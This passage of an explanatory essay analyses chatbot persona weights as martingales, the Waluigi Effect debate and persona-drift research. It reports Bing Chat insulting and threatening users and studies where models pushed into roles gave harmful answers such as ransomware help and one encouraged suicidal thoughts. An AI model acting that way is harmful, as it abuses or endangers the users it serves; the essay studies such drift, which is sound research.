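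A persona's expected odds can stay constant while its expected weight falls, so it also matters which of the two an argument uses. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) proves that the odds on a rival hypothesis are a martingale when the data come from the true one. When Erratic writes, the odds on Steady go from 1 to 2 after a polite reply and to 0 after a rude one, so they still average 1, but Steady's expected weight falls from 0.5 to 0.33. After ten replies, the odds are zero in 1,023 conversations out of 1,024 and 1,024 in the remaining one, which keeps the average at 1.

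Such misleading conversations are rare, and Bengio and colleagues bound their probability. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the weight on the true source never falls below $\delta$ times its starting value. For Erratic in Model Y, taking $\delta = 0.1$, the chance that its weight ever drops below 0.002 when it is writing is at most 10%. The exact probability is 1 in 16, the chance that Erratic opens with four polite replies.

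### When the average does move

The proof depended on a cancellation: the probability with which a reply appears has to be the same number as the denominator in Bayes' rule. If replies actually appear with some other probabilities $Q(u)$, the expected new weight is

$$w_n(z) \sum_u Q(u)\, \frac{P(u \mid c_n, z)}{P(u \mid c_n)}$$

and there is no general reason for the sum to equal 1. Four conditions keep it there. The model must write the text itself, the software must draw from the model's probabilities unaltered, the weights must take account of the whole conversation, and the model's predictions must match those of a mixture.

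The first condition fails when users or tools supply text, or when someone else writes the assistant's earlier turns. If a tester inserts one polite reply at the start of each conversation with Model X, Erratic's weight falls to 1/3 every time, with no rude replies to offset the drop. User messages can also shift the weight. Suppose the model predicts that 30% of people talking to Erratic open with an insult, compared with 10% of those talking to Steady. If users did behave this way, Erratic's average weight would stay at 0.5. But a tester who always opens with an insult raises Erratic's weight to 0.75 every time.

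The insult also makes the two ways of generating text no longer equivalent. A persona drawn before the conversation stays the same whatever the user says, so Erratic would answer the insult half of the time. In the predictor, the insult changes the weights, so Erratic answers three quarters of the time. A search result or an error message would have the same effect if the model assigned it a higher probability under one persona than another.

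Text from outside can even prevent the weights from settling. Bengio and colleagues consider two theories of a coin, one biased towards heads and the other equally biased towards tails, and update their weights on flips of a fair coin. The weights swing forever between values near 0 and near 1. A predictor's own samples can't cause this, because they are drawn from its mixture.

Sampling settings break the second condition. Most software that runs language models has a "temperature" setting, $T$, which raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. At temperature 1 nothing changes. Lower temperatures sharpen the distribution, making probable options more probable still. Treat each of Model X's replies as a single draw, although real software applies the setting to tokens. At temperature 0.5, the probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 become 0.9 and 0.1, and the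 expected weight on Erratic is

$$0.9 \times \tfrac{1}{3} + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.4$$

The model still updates on each reply as if it had come from the unsharpened distribution, so the extra polite replies count as evidence for Steady.

| How the first reply is chosen in Model X | Chance that it is polite | Expected weight on Erratic afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
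| Temperature 2 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Most probable reply every time | 1 | 0.33 |
| Tester inserts a rude reply | 0 | 1 |

A low temperature can favour a rude persona over a polite one. If an always-rude persona had a weight of 0.8 and Steady had the other 0.2, temperature 0.5 would raise the rude persona's expected weight to 0.94. Discarding improbable tokens before sampling can also bias the weights. In Model Y, a cutoff that removed any reply with a probability below 0.02 would prevent all rude replies, so Erratic's weight would fall towards zero in every conversation.

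Limited memory breaks the third condition, because a rude reply that has dropped out of the context no longer counts against Steady.

Only some prediction errors stop the weight from being a martingale. If training left Model X with a weight of 0.4 on Erratic when the training text called for 0.5, the weight would still be a martingale, starting from 0.4, because the proof requires the predictions to be consistent with one another but not accurate. It would not be a martingale if the network counted each polite reply as two. Starting from 0.5, one polite reply would then take Erratic's weight to 1/5, and the average after the first reply would be 0.75 × 1/5 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.4. An error that always goes in the same direction can add up over a long conversation. Falck and colleagues found departures from the martingale property in several real models. *From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues,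 2026) also reports departures, in tests where a model answered the same question repeatedly with its earlier answers in view.

### Martingale posteriors

Statisticians have a theory of what happens when a predictor repeatedly conditions on its own samples. *Martingale posterior distributions* (Fong, Holmes and Walker, 2021) starts from the idea that uncertainty about a quantity comes from missing data. A statistician could calculate the quantity from the complete population, and can use a predictor to fill in whatever part is missing.

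Predictive resampling draws the next observation from the predictor, adds it to the data, updates the predictor and repeats until the quantity of interest stops changing. Each run gives one possible value of that quantity, and the distribution of values over many runs from the same starting data is the martingale posterior. A language model that writes a long text already carries out one such run.

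Fong and colleagues illustrate the method with ten observations from a bell curve whose mean is unknown. Ordinary Bayesian analysis gives an estimate of 1.84 and a distribution of plausible values around it. They instead repeatedly extended the data with 1,000 simulated observations. The estimate settled on a different value in each run, and the spread of those values closely matched the ordinary Bayesian distribution. The match becomes exact as the runs grow longer, by a theorem of Doob's.

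In Model X, runs can be grouped by their long-run share of rude replies, so nobody has to list the personas beforehand. From the starting prompt, half of the runs settle at a share of zero and half at 0.5. After three polite replies, eight runs in nine settle at zero and one in nine at 0.5, and these fractions are the current persona weights. Baker and colleagues used much the same method to map a small network's starting distribution with 5,000 unprompted runs.

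The method of Fong and colleagues doesn't require the predictor to come from a prior and Bayes' rule, as long as its predictions converge and their expected limit equals the present prediction. Both conditions hold if the predictions are a martingale. Their simplest example is the Pólya urn, in which someone draws a ball, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. Imagine a chatbot whose urn starts with one polite ball and one rude ball. Each reply copies the tone of a ball drawn at random, so the bot only imitates its own record. The share of rude balls is a martingale, and it settles at a different value in each conversation, with all values from 0 to 1 equally likely. The transcripts have the same distribution as those of a mixture with a continuous range of personas, each with its own fixed rate of rudeness, so a reader can't tell from the text whether the bot is imitating itself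 or inferring a hidden persona.

Later work has extended the approach to time series and finite mixtures, according to *Post-Corrected Raw-Score Martingale Posterior Sampling for von Mises-Fisher Models* (2026). The practical difficulty with language models is that the results depend on the sampling settings. At temperature 0.5, only about 15% of Model X's conversations would settle on Erratic, so someone running the procedure would estimate Erratic's starting weight at less than a third of its true value.

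## Checking the claim that long conversations end in a bad persona

In March 2023, Cleo Nardo argued that a chatbot that talks long enough will turn into a bad character and stay one. The martingale result rules this out for an exact mixture predictor that samples from itself, because the probability that a bad persona takes over is no higher than its starting weight. But real chatbots are not exact mixture predictors, and people who replied to Nardo found conditions under which part of the claim holds.

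### The argument in steps

*The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* takes its name from Waluigi, the villainous counterpart of Luigi in Nintendo's Mario games. Its example is a chatbot named Bob, whose prompt shows him agreeing that croissants are terrible. Someone who hates croissants might say that, but so might someone who loves them and is hiding it from a hostile questioner. Nardo calls the sincere character a luigi and the pretender a waluigi.

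Nardo gives three reasons to expect a pretender in the mixture. Rules tend to appear in texts where somebody breaks them. Specifying a character takes a lot of detail, but once the detail is there, the character's opposite needs only a few changes of sign. And stories that introduce a hero usually go on to introduce a villain with the reverse traits. If these reasons are good, they show that the bad persona starts with some weight. The claim that it eventually wins needs a further argument, which goes roughly like this:

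1. The chatbot starts as a mixture of a good character and a bad one.
2. Some lines are likely from the bad character and very unlikely from the good one, so each reply has some chance of containing such a line.
3. A single bad line removes the good character from the mixture permanently.
4. No line removes the bad character, because it is pretending to be good and can write anything the good one would.
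5. Therefore every conversation that goes on long enough ends in the bad character.

Model X, the even mixture of Steady and Erratic, satisfies the first three steps. The fourth step is true of any single reply but false of a long run, because ten polite replies together reduce Erratic's weight in the mixture to almost zero.

Nardo connects the fourth step to the asymmetry of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average rate at which evidence builds up for whichever persona is writing. The divergence is asymmetric here, but this affects only how fast each persona wins, and each still wins half of the conversations. When Steady writes, the odds in its favour double with each reply. When Erratic writes, the divergence is infinite, because Steady could never produce a rude reply. Erratic therefore wins as soon as it gives one.

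### The objection and the concession

In the comments under the essay, the AI researcher Leo Gao (leogao) identified a mistake in the last step of the argument. If a model had the same chance of switching permanently to the bad character at every step, it would eventually do so. But the chance falls as the conversation continues, because each good line makes all later bad lines a little less likely. Gao argued that the bad character is certain to win only if the good character had no weight at the start.

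Vivek Hebbar then gave the objection numbers, using an example identical to Model X except that the replies are the letters A and B. While the replies stay polite, the chance that the next one is rude goes 1/4, 1/6, 1/10, 1/18 and so on, roughly halving each time. The chance that a rude reply has appeared by reply $n$ is $0.5 - 0.5/2^n$, which tends to 0.5. The step-by-step argument implicitly keeps the chance at 1/4:

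| Replies | Chance of a rude reply by then, if the risk stays at 1/4 | The same chance in Model X |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.4995 |
| 100 | above 0.999999 | 0.5 |

Nardo conceded that the critics were probably right about the mathematics, and that "attractor" might be the wrong word. Nardo had meant that the good character's weight can grow only slowly, and that this growth can always be reversed, whereas the bad character's weight can jump to 1 in a single token.

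Nardo also revised the example so that training has already eliminated characters who are rude half of the time, and the remaining bad characters behave perfectly until a particular phrase triggers bad behaviour. (Whether training favours such characters is a separate question.) Polite replies are no evidence for or against a perfect mimic, so its weight stays the same as they accumulate. A mimic with a starting weight of 0.02 is still behind 2% of conversations after a thousand polite replies.

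In an intermediate case, suppose a good and a bad character each start with a weight of 0.5, and the bad one would produce a bad line at some point in three quarters of its conversations. As the polite replies continue, the good character's weight rises but never passes 0.8, because a quarter of the bad character's conversations look exactly like good ones. The chance of ever seeing a bad line is 0.5 × 0.75, or 0.375. An observer could therefore never become sure that the character is good, even though most conversations would never go wrong.

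### What a limited memory changes

Tom Shlomi and Abram Demski partly defended the claim in the same discussion. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text, so in a long enough conversation the early evidence drops out.

If Model X sees only the last ten replies, Erratic's weight is 1/1025 after ten polite ones. After an eleventh polite reply, the model still sees ten polite replies, so the weight doesn't change. Each further reply therefore has a 1/2050 chance of being rude until one is rude, which takes 2,050 replies on average. Every conversation with this version eventually contains a rude reply, whereas half of all conversations with the original Model X never do.

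This is enough to show that a bad line will come, but not that the bad persona then stays. After the rude reply, Steady's weight is zero while any rude reply remains in memory, so the model writes as Erratic does, politely half of the time. It eventually writes ten polite replies in a row, which takes 2,046 replies on average. The memory then contains nothing rude, and Erratic's weight returns to 1/1025.

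So the conversation alternates between the two personas, spending about half its time with each. Over the long run a quarter of the replies are rude, the same average as for Model X with unlimited memory. With forgetting, the rude replies come in stretches of every conversation rather than in only half of the conversations, but their overall share doesn't increase.

For the change to be permanent, the bad persona must also behave differently after it has revealed itself. Shlomi assumed that once it has been rude, it is always rude, because it no longer has any reason to pretend. The memory then always contains a rude reply, so Steady never regains any weight and the change is permanent. This assumption is plausible for some characters, but it doesn't fit Erratic or a quick-tempered person who snaps and then apologises.

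Nardo's follow-up, *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)*, treats a model with limited memory as a finite-state Markov chain, a system with a finite number of states in which the next state depends only on the present one. Here a state is everything the model can currently see, and specifying one for GPT-3 takes a 9,628-digit number. Replying to Demski, Nardo accepted that limited memory favours characters who can be identified from a short stretch of text, which helps the bad character, but no longer held that a bad ending was inevitable. A conversation can also get stuck elsewhere, for example in repeating one word endlessly.

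The finite number of states causes a problem for any claim about what happens "eventually". A language model gives every token some probability above zero. With finitely many states, one of these probabilities is the smallest, so the chance of any particular short text never falls below some fixed level above zero. If the software samples without discarding unlikely tokens and the conversation never ends, an insult is certain to appear at some point, but so is any other short text, such as a recipe for lemon cake. Even Shlomi's permanently rude character would occasionally write enough polite replies in a row to push the rude ones out of the context window.

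The table therefore gives the average wait for a rude reply once polite replies have filled the memory. It compares Erratic with a subtler persona that is rude in one reply out of a hundred. Each starts with a weight of 0.5 against Steady.

| Replies in memory | Wait if the bad persona is Erratic | Wait if it is rude once in a hundred replies |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,050 | 211 |
| 100 | about 2.5 × 10³⁰ | 373 |
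| 1,000 | above 10³⁰⁰ | about 2.3 million |

With a memory of a hundred replies, forgetting doesn't matter for a persona that shows itself as readily as Erratic. It still matters for the subtler persona, which is polite 99% of the time, because a hundred polite replies are only weak evidence against it.

The wait for a rude reply also depends on what the software drops. If it always keeps the developer's opening instructions and drops only the oldest replies, the instructions remain as evidence. Suppose they are ten times as probable in a conversation with Steady as in one with Erratic. With a ten-reply memory, the wait then rises from 2,050 replies to about 20,500.

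### When a bad line is certain to come

A general test covers all of these cases. Let $h_n$ be the chance that reply $n$ is bad, given that none of the earlier ones was. The probability that no bad reply ever appears is

$$(1-h_1)(1-h_2)(1-h_3)\cdots$$

If no $h_n$ equals 1, this product is positive exactly when the sum $h_1 + h_2 + h_3 + \cdots$ is finite.

The proof has two cases. If the sum $h_1+h_2+\cdots$ is infinite, the product is zero, because $1-h$ is never more than $e^{-h}$ and so the product is at most $e^{-(h_1+h_2+\cdots)}$. If the sum is finite, the terms beyond some reply add up to less than a half. The chance of a bad reply after that point is therefore less than a half, and the chance of getting that far without one is above zero, so the product is above zero.

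In Model X the chances of a bad reply are 1/4, 1/6, 1/10, 1/18 and so on. They add up to about 0.63, and the product of the corresponding chances of a good reply is 0.5, so half of all conversations stay clean for ever. With a ten-reply memory the chance of a bad reply levels off at 1/2050, and the sum grows without limit. A conversation can stay clean for ever only if the chance of a bad reply falls towards zero fast enough to keep the sum finite. For example, half of all conversations stay clean if the chances are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, whereas none do if they are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on.

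The Pólya urn chatbot, which only imitates its own record, follows the slower sequence, in which the chance of a rude reply after $n$ polite ones is $1/(n+2)$. About 9% of its conversations are still entirely polite after ten replies, about 1% after a hundred, and none in the limit. But the long-run share of rude replies still averages one half across conversations, so a bad line can be certain to appear eventually without the bad persona taking over.

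The commenter TekhneMakre doubted the objection, asking why a model's hypotheses should include "behave well for ever" at all. Hebbar's example assumes that this hypothesis has half of the weight. We can describe a model by the whole conversations it might produce or by its rule for the next reply. A rule can give every possible next reply some probability and still give none to an endless polite conversation. The urn's rule is an example, because the equivalent mixture of personas gives no weight to a rudeness rate of exactly zero.

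TekhneMakre is right that the answer depends on an assumption that data can't settle, since no finite amount of training text can show whether a character would have behaved well forever. But real conversations are finite too. For a conversation of 200 replies, the mixture only has to include characters who stay polite for 200 replies, and it is enough to add up the chance of a bad reply at each turn. If those 200 chances sum to 0.01, the chance of any bad reply in the conversation is at most 1%, whatever would have happened afterwards.

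### Characters who change sides

We have assumed so far that good and bad characters differ from the start, but fiction also has many characters who start out good and become bad. Suppose a persona is polite at first but has a 1% chance of turning rude at each reply, and never turns back. It will have turned rude in about 10% of conversations after ten replies, about 63% after a hundred, and over 99% after five hundred.

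This produces the outcome the Waluigi argument predicted, but in that argument a bad character was hidden from the start and eventually revealed, whereas here the character is good until it turns. However long the character has been polite, its risk of turning at the next reply is still 1%. The martingale result still holds, since the weight of "a person who may turn" stays the same on average, but the share of conversations in which that person has already turned keeps growing.

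Two further assumptions affect how far the bad share grows. If a character that has turned bad has a 0.5% chance of reforming with each reply, the share that is bad at any moment levels off at two thirds instead of 100%. If characters who might turn make up only half of the mixture and Steady makes up the rest, at most half of all conversations ever turn, and about 32% have turned after a hundred replies.

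The direction of change depends on the stories in the training text. Some people who replied to Nardo thought that good characters turn out to be bad more often than the reverse. That seems right for thrillers but less so for redemption stories, and nobody in the exchange counted how often each plot occurs. Chat transcripts, technical forums and manuals are also a better guide than stories to how an assistant's conversation continues, and people in them rarely turn into villains.

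In principle, an observer could tell the two mechanisms apart by running many fresh conversations and measuring, at each reply, the fraction of still-polite conversations that turn rude. Under a fixed mixture like Model X, this fraction falls quickly, because conversations with bad personas turn rude early and are no longer counted. If every polite character can turn rude at the same rate, the fraction stays level.

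### The Sydney transcripts

Nardo's main evidence came from Bing Chat, the chatbot Microsoft added to its search engine in February 2023, known internally as Sydney. Users posted conversations in which it insulted or threatened them, or declared its love. Nardo drew on examples gathered in the forum post *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, and observed that the chatbot often switched from polite to rude but never switched back.

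The transcripts show that a deployed assistant could become hostile over a conversation, which was news at the time, but they are poor evidence that long conversations generally end that way. People posted these exchanges because they were shocking, and the post collected them for the same reason. People rarely share long chats that stay uneventful, so the collection can't show what share of long conversations became hostile. A user who receives a threat may also take a screenshot and leave, so the record would miss any later return to politeness.

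Taken at face value, the one-way pattern doesn't fit Nardo's explanation very well either. A character who is only sometimes rude, as the essay assumes, should often have become polite again after its first rude reply. Erratic would write five rude replies in a row only once in 32 attempts. Persistent hostility fits better with a character who stays rude once it stops pretending to be polite, or with a model that copies the tone of its last few replies.

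Microsoft had far better data than its critics. *Bing Unbound*, a news roundup, reports that the company explained after a week and a half that long sessions confused the model. Microsoft limited users to five inputs per session, then relaxed the limit to six. This is some evidence that length mattered, but it fits the original argument badly. In Model X, 50% of conversations ever contain a rude reply, and 48% contain one within the first five replies, so a limit of five would hardly have helped. If a character had a 1% chance of turning bad at each reply, the limit would have cut the share of conversations that turn bad from 39% over fifty replies to 5%. Microsoft's diagnosis therefore suggests a risk that persisted or grew during the session. We can't tell from the company's explanation whether the cause was the model's own replies or users who spent the session provoking it.

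### Measurements of persona drift

Researchers have since measured how assistants change over long conversations, which they call persona drift. They choose the conversations before seeing the outcome, which avoids the worst of the selection problem.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied the activations of three open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. Activations are the numbers a network computes as it processes text. They recorded them while each model answered questions as its normal self and in a wide range of roles, such as editor, jester and ghost. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the average activations for the normal assistant and the average for the other roles. A model's position along this axis indicates how closely it resembles the usual assistant at that moment.

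They then ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four subject areas, with another AI system playing the user. The models stayed within the assistant's normal range in coding and writing conversations. They moved well away from it when the user was working through emotional problems as if in therapy, or wanted to discuss the AI's nature and self-awareness. This happened with all three models and all three systems that played the user. If a long conversation were enough by itself to bring out another persona, the coding conversations should have drifted too. However, fifteen turns is rather short for testing a claim about long conversations.

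The content of the user's latest message accounted for between 53% and 77% of the variation in the model's next position, but only 10% of the variation in the change from its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends mostly on the latest message rather than on where the model was before. This is reasonable, because if each message largely sets the position, the size of the change must also depend on the message before it. But the users in these conversations were responding to the model. A model that makes an odd remark about its inner life will get more questions about it, so its earlier output can still be driving the drift through the user's replies.

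In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested much longer conversations, using 57 real programming sessions that volunteers donated, the longest with 2,484 user turns. At several points in a session, they copied the context and asked the model an unrelated question in the copy, such as its favourite programming language, so that the question couldn't affect the session itself. For comparison, they asked the same questions after filler text of equal length. A separate model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it matched the usual assistant manner. On one representative session, 17 of the 23 models tested scored at least 0.3 points lower than they did after the filler.

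Lu and colleagues did not find drift in coding, but the two teams measured different things. In the programming sessions, a typical drifted answer was that the model preferred Python, when it would normally have said it had no preferences. That is a change of manner and hardly suggests a bad persona. The drop had often appeared by the earliest point measured and did not grow steadily afterwards, which does not fit a gradual drift. The comparison with filler suggests that the content of the session mattered more than its length, and other real sessions had a similar effect.

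The programming sessions also provide evidence about whether limited memory causes the drift. When a session outgrows the context, the software compacts it by replacing the full history with a shorter version, which happened 169 times in the donated sessions. If the new manner came from forgetting early evidence, compaction should have strengthened it, but Ding and colleagues found that compaction neither reliably strengthened nor reset the drift. Inserting one short exchange, with a reminder of the assistant's identity and an example of the intended style, restored the normal manner in nearly all the models measured. Control versions of the exchange suggest that almost any change of register might do the same. This recovery is hard to explain if the original persona had permanently disappeared from the mixture.

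A model can also leave the usual assistant persona without taking on a bad one. Lu and colleagues had models play one of 275 roles for a turn, then asked a harmful question, such as how to carry out a ransomware attack. Models that had moved further from the assistant persona gave harmful answers more often, with moderate correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. But models playing demons gave more harmful answers than models playing angels, even though the two roles were about equally far from the assistant. Some of the conversations in which models drifted did become dangerous, including one in which a model ended up encouraging suicidal thoughts in a simulated user who was in distress.

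Long conversations between two AI systems come closest to a model running on its own output. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. When both debaters were copies of the same model, their replies started out similar to those of other models and then moved towards a style specific to that model, whatever the topic. Repeated runs ended in similar states. When the debaters were different models, each tended to move towards the other's style, but some models had more influence than others. Claude Haiku strongly influenced its partners, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced.

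These conversations do have something like an attractor, but it is an exaggerated version of the good character rather than its opposite. In the best-known example, two copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to near-wordless symbols. Ko and Geiping say this happens in more than 90% of such conversations, and mention one possible explanation, that each copy returns a slightly stronger version of the other's friendliness. A steady push like this would break the martingale property, which is a more serious departure from the ideal predictor than anything in the Waluigi argument.

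A model can even drift from an unusual persona back to the ordinary assistant. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews studies in which a developer or user assigns the model a role or a set of rules. As the conversation grows, the opening instructions lose influence relative to later text, and models gradually return to their default way of responding. A model told to play a villain can therefore become better behaved over a long conversation. One of the reviewed studies found significant drift from instructions within eight rounds.

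## Testing whether real models update this way

The martingale result describes an exact mixture predictor, and real networks only approximate one. Researchers can't read a chatbot's persona weights directly, so they have mostly tested simpler predictions, such as the next coin flip in a list or the answer to a multiple-choice question.

The tester has the model give an answer, adds that answer to its context, and has it answer again, perhaps a hundred times. The tester repeats this run many times from the same starting prompt and averages the model's predictions at each position. If the average prediction for the tenth answer differs from the average for the first by more than chance would explain, the predictions are not a martingale.

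### What such a test can detect

Some forecasts would pass a martingale test for any model, even one that has nothing in common with a mixture of personas. One example is the probability that the tenth reply will be rude, calculated by running the conversation forward many times from the current context. If the model samples from its own unaltered probabilities, this forecast is always a martingale, because its value before a reply is the average of its values after each reply the model might give.

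An informative test therefore has to compare predictions for different positions. Model X passes such a test because its personas have fixed habits. A model can fail either by weighing the evidence wrongly or by correctly predicting a writer whose habits change. Researchers reduce this ambiguity by choosing tasks where the order of the items shouldn't matter, such as repeated flips of one coin.

A stable average isn't enough to show that a model behaves like such a mixture. For example, a chatbot's first reply might be polite or rude with equal probability, and each later reply might repeat the tone of the previous one 90% of the time. Half of its replies are rude at every position, so the average is stable. But after a rude reply, the probability of another rude reply is 0.9 one reply later and only 0.66 five replies later. In Model X both probabilities are 0.5, since a rude reply shows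 that Erratic is writing. A thorough test must also check how well each reply predicts the later ones.

### Coin flips, random numbers and invented patients

Falck and colleagues motivate their test with a drug trial that has results for 50 of its 100 patients. Suppose someone uses a language model to predict the result for patient 51. If the model first generates results for the other missing patients, its prediction for patient 51 should stay the same on average, because the generated results contain no new information. They call a systematic change in the prediction an "introspective hallucination".

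The tests used three artificial tasks. In the first, the prompt listed flips of a coin that came up 1 with probability 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. In the second, it listed numbers from a bell curve with a variance of 1 and a mean of −1, 0 or 1. The third used patient records for a made-up disease, which affected 70% of patients with a fever and 30% of those without. The model was told in the prompt that the observations were independent and came from the same source, and it then continued the list.

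For the coins and bell curves, the prompt contained 20, 50 or 100 observations. The model added either half as many or twice as many again, in 200 separate runs. Falck and colleagues then calculated two statistics:

$$T_1 = \frac{2}{Jm}\sum_{j,\,i}\left[g(z_{j,i}) - g(z_{j,\,i+m/2})\right]$$

$$T_{2,k} = \frac{1}{Jm}\sum_{j,\,i} z_{j,i}\left[z_{j,\,i+1} - z_{j,\,i+k}\right]$$

Here $J$ is the number of runs, $m$ the number of items the model added in each, and $z_{j,i}$ the $i$-th item it added in run $j$. Both sums cover every run, with $i$ going from 1 to $m/2$ in $T_1$ and from 1 to $m-k-1$ in $T_{2,k}$. The function $g$ is either the item itself or its square. $T_1$ compares the first half of each continuation with the second half, so it detects a drift in the average. $T_{2,k}$ compares how strongly an item is related to the next one and to the one $k$ places later, so it would detect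 the chatbot that copies its last tone. Both should be close to zero if the model is Bayesian and treats the items as draws from one source. To allow for chance, the researchers calculated the same statistics on continuations from an ideal Bayesian predictor, and counted a model as deviating if its result fell outside the range that contained 95% of the ideal results.

On the coin task, most models passed when the continuation was half as long as the data. GPT-4 was the main exception. Failures were more common when the continuation was twice as long as the data. Llama 2 and Mistral, two open models with 7 billion parameters, also produced continuations ten times as long as the data, and these drifted steadily towards more 1s.

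The models did worse on the other tasks. In one bell-curve setting, with a true mean of −1 and 100 observations, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 had a different fault, which was that its numbers had a variance of only 0.71. The variance should be at least 1, because each number has a variance of 1 even if the mean is known exactly, and uncertainty about the mean can only add to that. On the patient records, both models tested, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, deviated from the ideal predictor.

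The tests are harder to pass on longer runs, partly because small errors accumulate. If a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each item, it will go wrong at least once in 22% of runs of 25 items and 63% of runs of 100. Falck and colleagues anticipated this and discarded runs with extreme averages, so a few runs that went badly wrong don't explain the failures.

They also checked whether the models became more certain at the right rate. The distribution of outcomes across runs, called the martingale posterior, should narrow as the prompt includes more observations. It narrowed more slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 than for an ideal predictor, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had few observations.

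GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only models in the set that OpenAI had post-trained to follow instructions, generally did worst. GPT-3.5 also did worse than the largest GPT-3, which is otherwise broadly similar. Falck and colleagues suggest that post-training may make a model's updating less Bayesian. The evidence comes from very few models, but the effect would matter a lot if real, because nearly every chatbot is post-trained. Training can also help. When they trained a small GPT-3 on 10,000 similar coin sequences, it came closer to passing but still failed some of the checks.

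The paper concludes that these results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. That is fair for the exact hypothesis, but the short coin runs leave room for a weaker one, in which a model is approximately Bayesian for a while and the approximation gets worse as it writes more. The set-up also differs in an important way from an ordinary chat, which marks which text the assistant wrote. Falck and colleagues made sure that the models couldn't tell their own items from the original data, which for GPT-4 meant pasting each new item into the user's part of the prompt.

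### Answering the same question again and again

Generating coin flips is an unusual task for a language model, so Kim and colleagues chose one closer to normal use. They gave a model a multiple-choice question and told it to list 100 answers, one letter per line. Because only a few letters were possible, they could read the model's exact probability for each one at every step instead of estimating it from samples.

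They first tried this with the post-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, on a question from CommonsenseQA, a collection of five-option common-sense questions. The average probabilities moved noticeably over roughly the first five answers and then levelled off. They compare this to the "burn-in" of a statistical simulation, the early stretch that analysts discard. They measured drift in Llama and OLMo-3-7B, another open model, across 50 questions from three collections.

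Two interventions reduced the drift, and combining them worked best. In the first, the researchers asked the model the plain question five separate times and put its answers in the prompt as "seeds". In the second, they fine-tuned the model so that its predictions for early answers matched its predictions for answers a few places later. They fine-tuned only on CommonsenseQA questions, but this also reduced drift on the two other collections.

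However, the prediction that a model settles on need not be the one it started with. Kim and colleagues measured how often Llama's preferred option was correct:

| How Llama-3.1-8B answered | TinyMMLU | AI2-ARC | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated answers, no seeds | 46.0% | 62.6% | 50.0% |
| Repeated answers, five seeds | 61.2% | 80.7% | 78.0% |
| Asked once, plain question | 61.2% | 80.5% | 78.0% |

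Kim and colleagues describe the settled prediction as the model's "true" belief. That is hard to reconcile with the top row, where the repeated answers are far less accurate than a single direct answer. The long instructions for producing the list may explain some of the gap, since the direct question didn't include them.

Those instructions also limit what we can infer from the drift about ordinary conversations. They tell the model to draw each answer independently of its earlier ones. A model that obeyed perfectly would give the same probabilities at every line, so the drift partly measures a failure to follow instructions. In a conversation, each reply is supposed to depend on what came before, so the fact that Llama's answers settled after five is no reason to expect a chatbot's persona to settle after five replies.

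Kim and colleagues stress that a stable average is necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property, and that the property doesn't guarantee accurate confidence. On CommonsenseQA, five seeds reduced Llama's drift but raised its calibration error, the typical gap between its confidence and its accuracy, from 0.13 to 0.20. A model that always gave each of the five options a probability of 20%, regardless of the question and its earlier answers, would be a perfect martingale, but its probabilities wouldn't help anyone identify the correct answer.

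### Confidence that grows during reasoning

Many assistants write out their reasoning before they answer, and the model conditions on this text too. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's opinion early in its reasoning predicts which way the opinion will move. The questions came from forecasting sites, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and acceptance decisions at a machine-learning conference. GPT-4o read the reasoning step by step and scored from 0 to 1 how strongly it favoured a claim.

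They then fitted a straight line to the changes:

$$b_{\text{later}} - b_{\text{earlier}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\, b_{\text{earlier}} + \varepsilon$$

Here $b$ is the judged belief and $\varepsilon$ is the part of the change that the line doesn't explain. The slope $\beta_1$ is the Martingale Score. If the current belief doesn't predict the direction of the change, the slope is zero. A positive slope means that strong beliefs tend to rise relative to weak ones, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. With a slope of 0.1, a claim with a score of 0.8 gains 0.06 more at each step than a claim with a score of 0.2.

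They tested six models with three different system prompts. When a model reasoned on its own, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject. The average slope was 0.04 for forecasting, 0.09 for conference papers and 0.10 for the Reddit questions. An instruction to think critically made little difference overall. When two copies of a model debated a forecasting question, 12 of the 18 slopes were slightly negative, and none was reliably different from zero.

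On the forecasting questions, setups with slopes further from zero also tended to produce less accurate forecasts. This suggests that the score detects a real fault in the reasoning, but it doesn't show that entrenchment caused the errors. A model that knows little about a topic might both forecast badly and stay close to its first guess.

The score can miss a drift that the repeated-answer test would detect, and vice versa. Kim and colleagues averaged many runs of the same question, whereas He and colleagues compared different questions. If reasoning raised every belief by 0.05, the average would rise, but the constant $\beta_0$ would absorb the whole change and the score would be zero. The score would be positive if reasoning raised high beliefs and lowered low beliefs by equal amounts, even though the average across questions might not change.

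The use of a judge could also affect the slopes. Random scoring errors can't explain the positive slopes, because they would push the slope down. If the first score is too high by chance, the next will tend to be lower. A change in writing style is a more serious worry. People often hedge at the start of an argument and commit at the end, and a model that imitates this would show a positive slope even if its conclusion was never in doubt.

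A model's actual chance of reaching a given conclusion can't drift on average when its sampling is unaltered. A positive score therefore points to a mismatch between how confident the text sounds and how the reasoning is likely to end, but doesn't directly show that the network miscounts evidence. An observer who rated the early replies of a conversation for rudeness could make the same mistake by treating that rating as a persona weight.

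### Fitting a Bayesian model to personas

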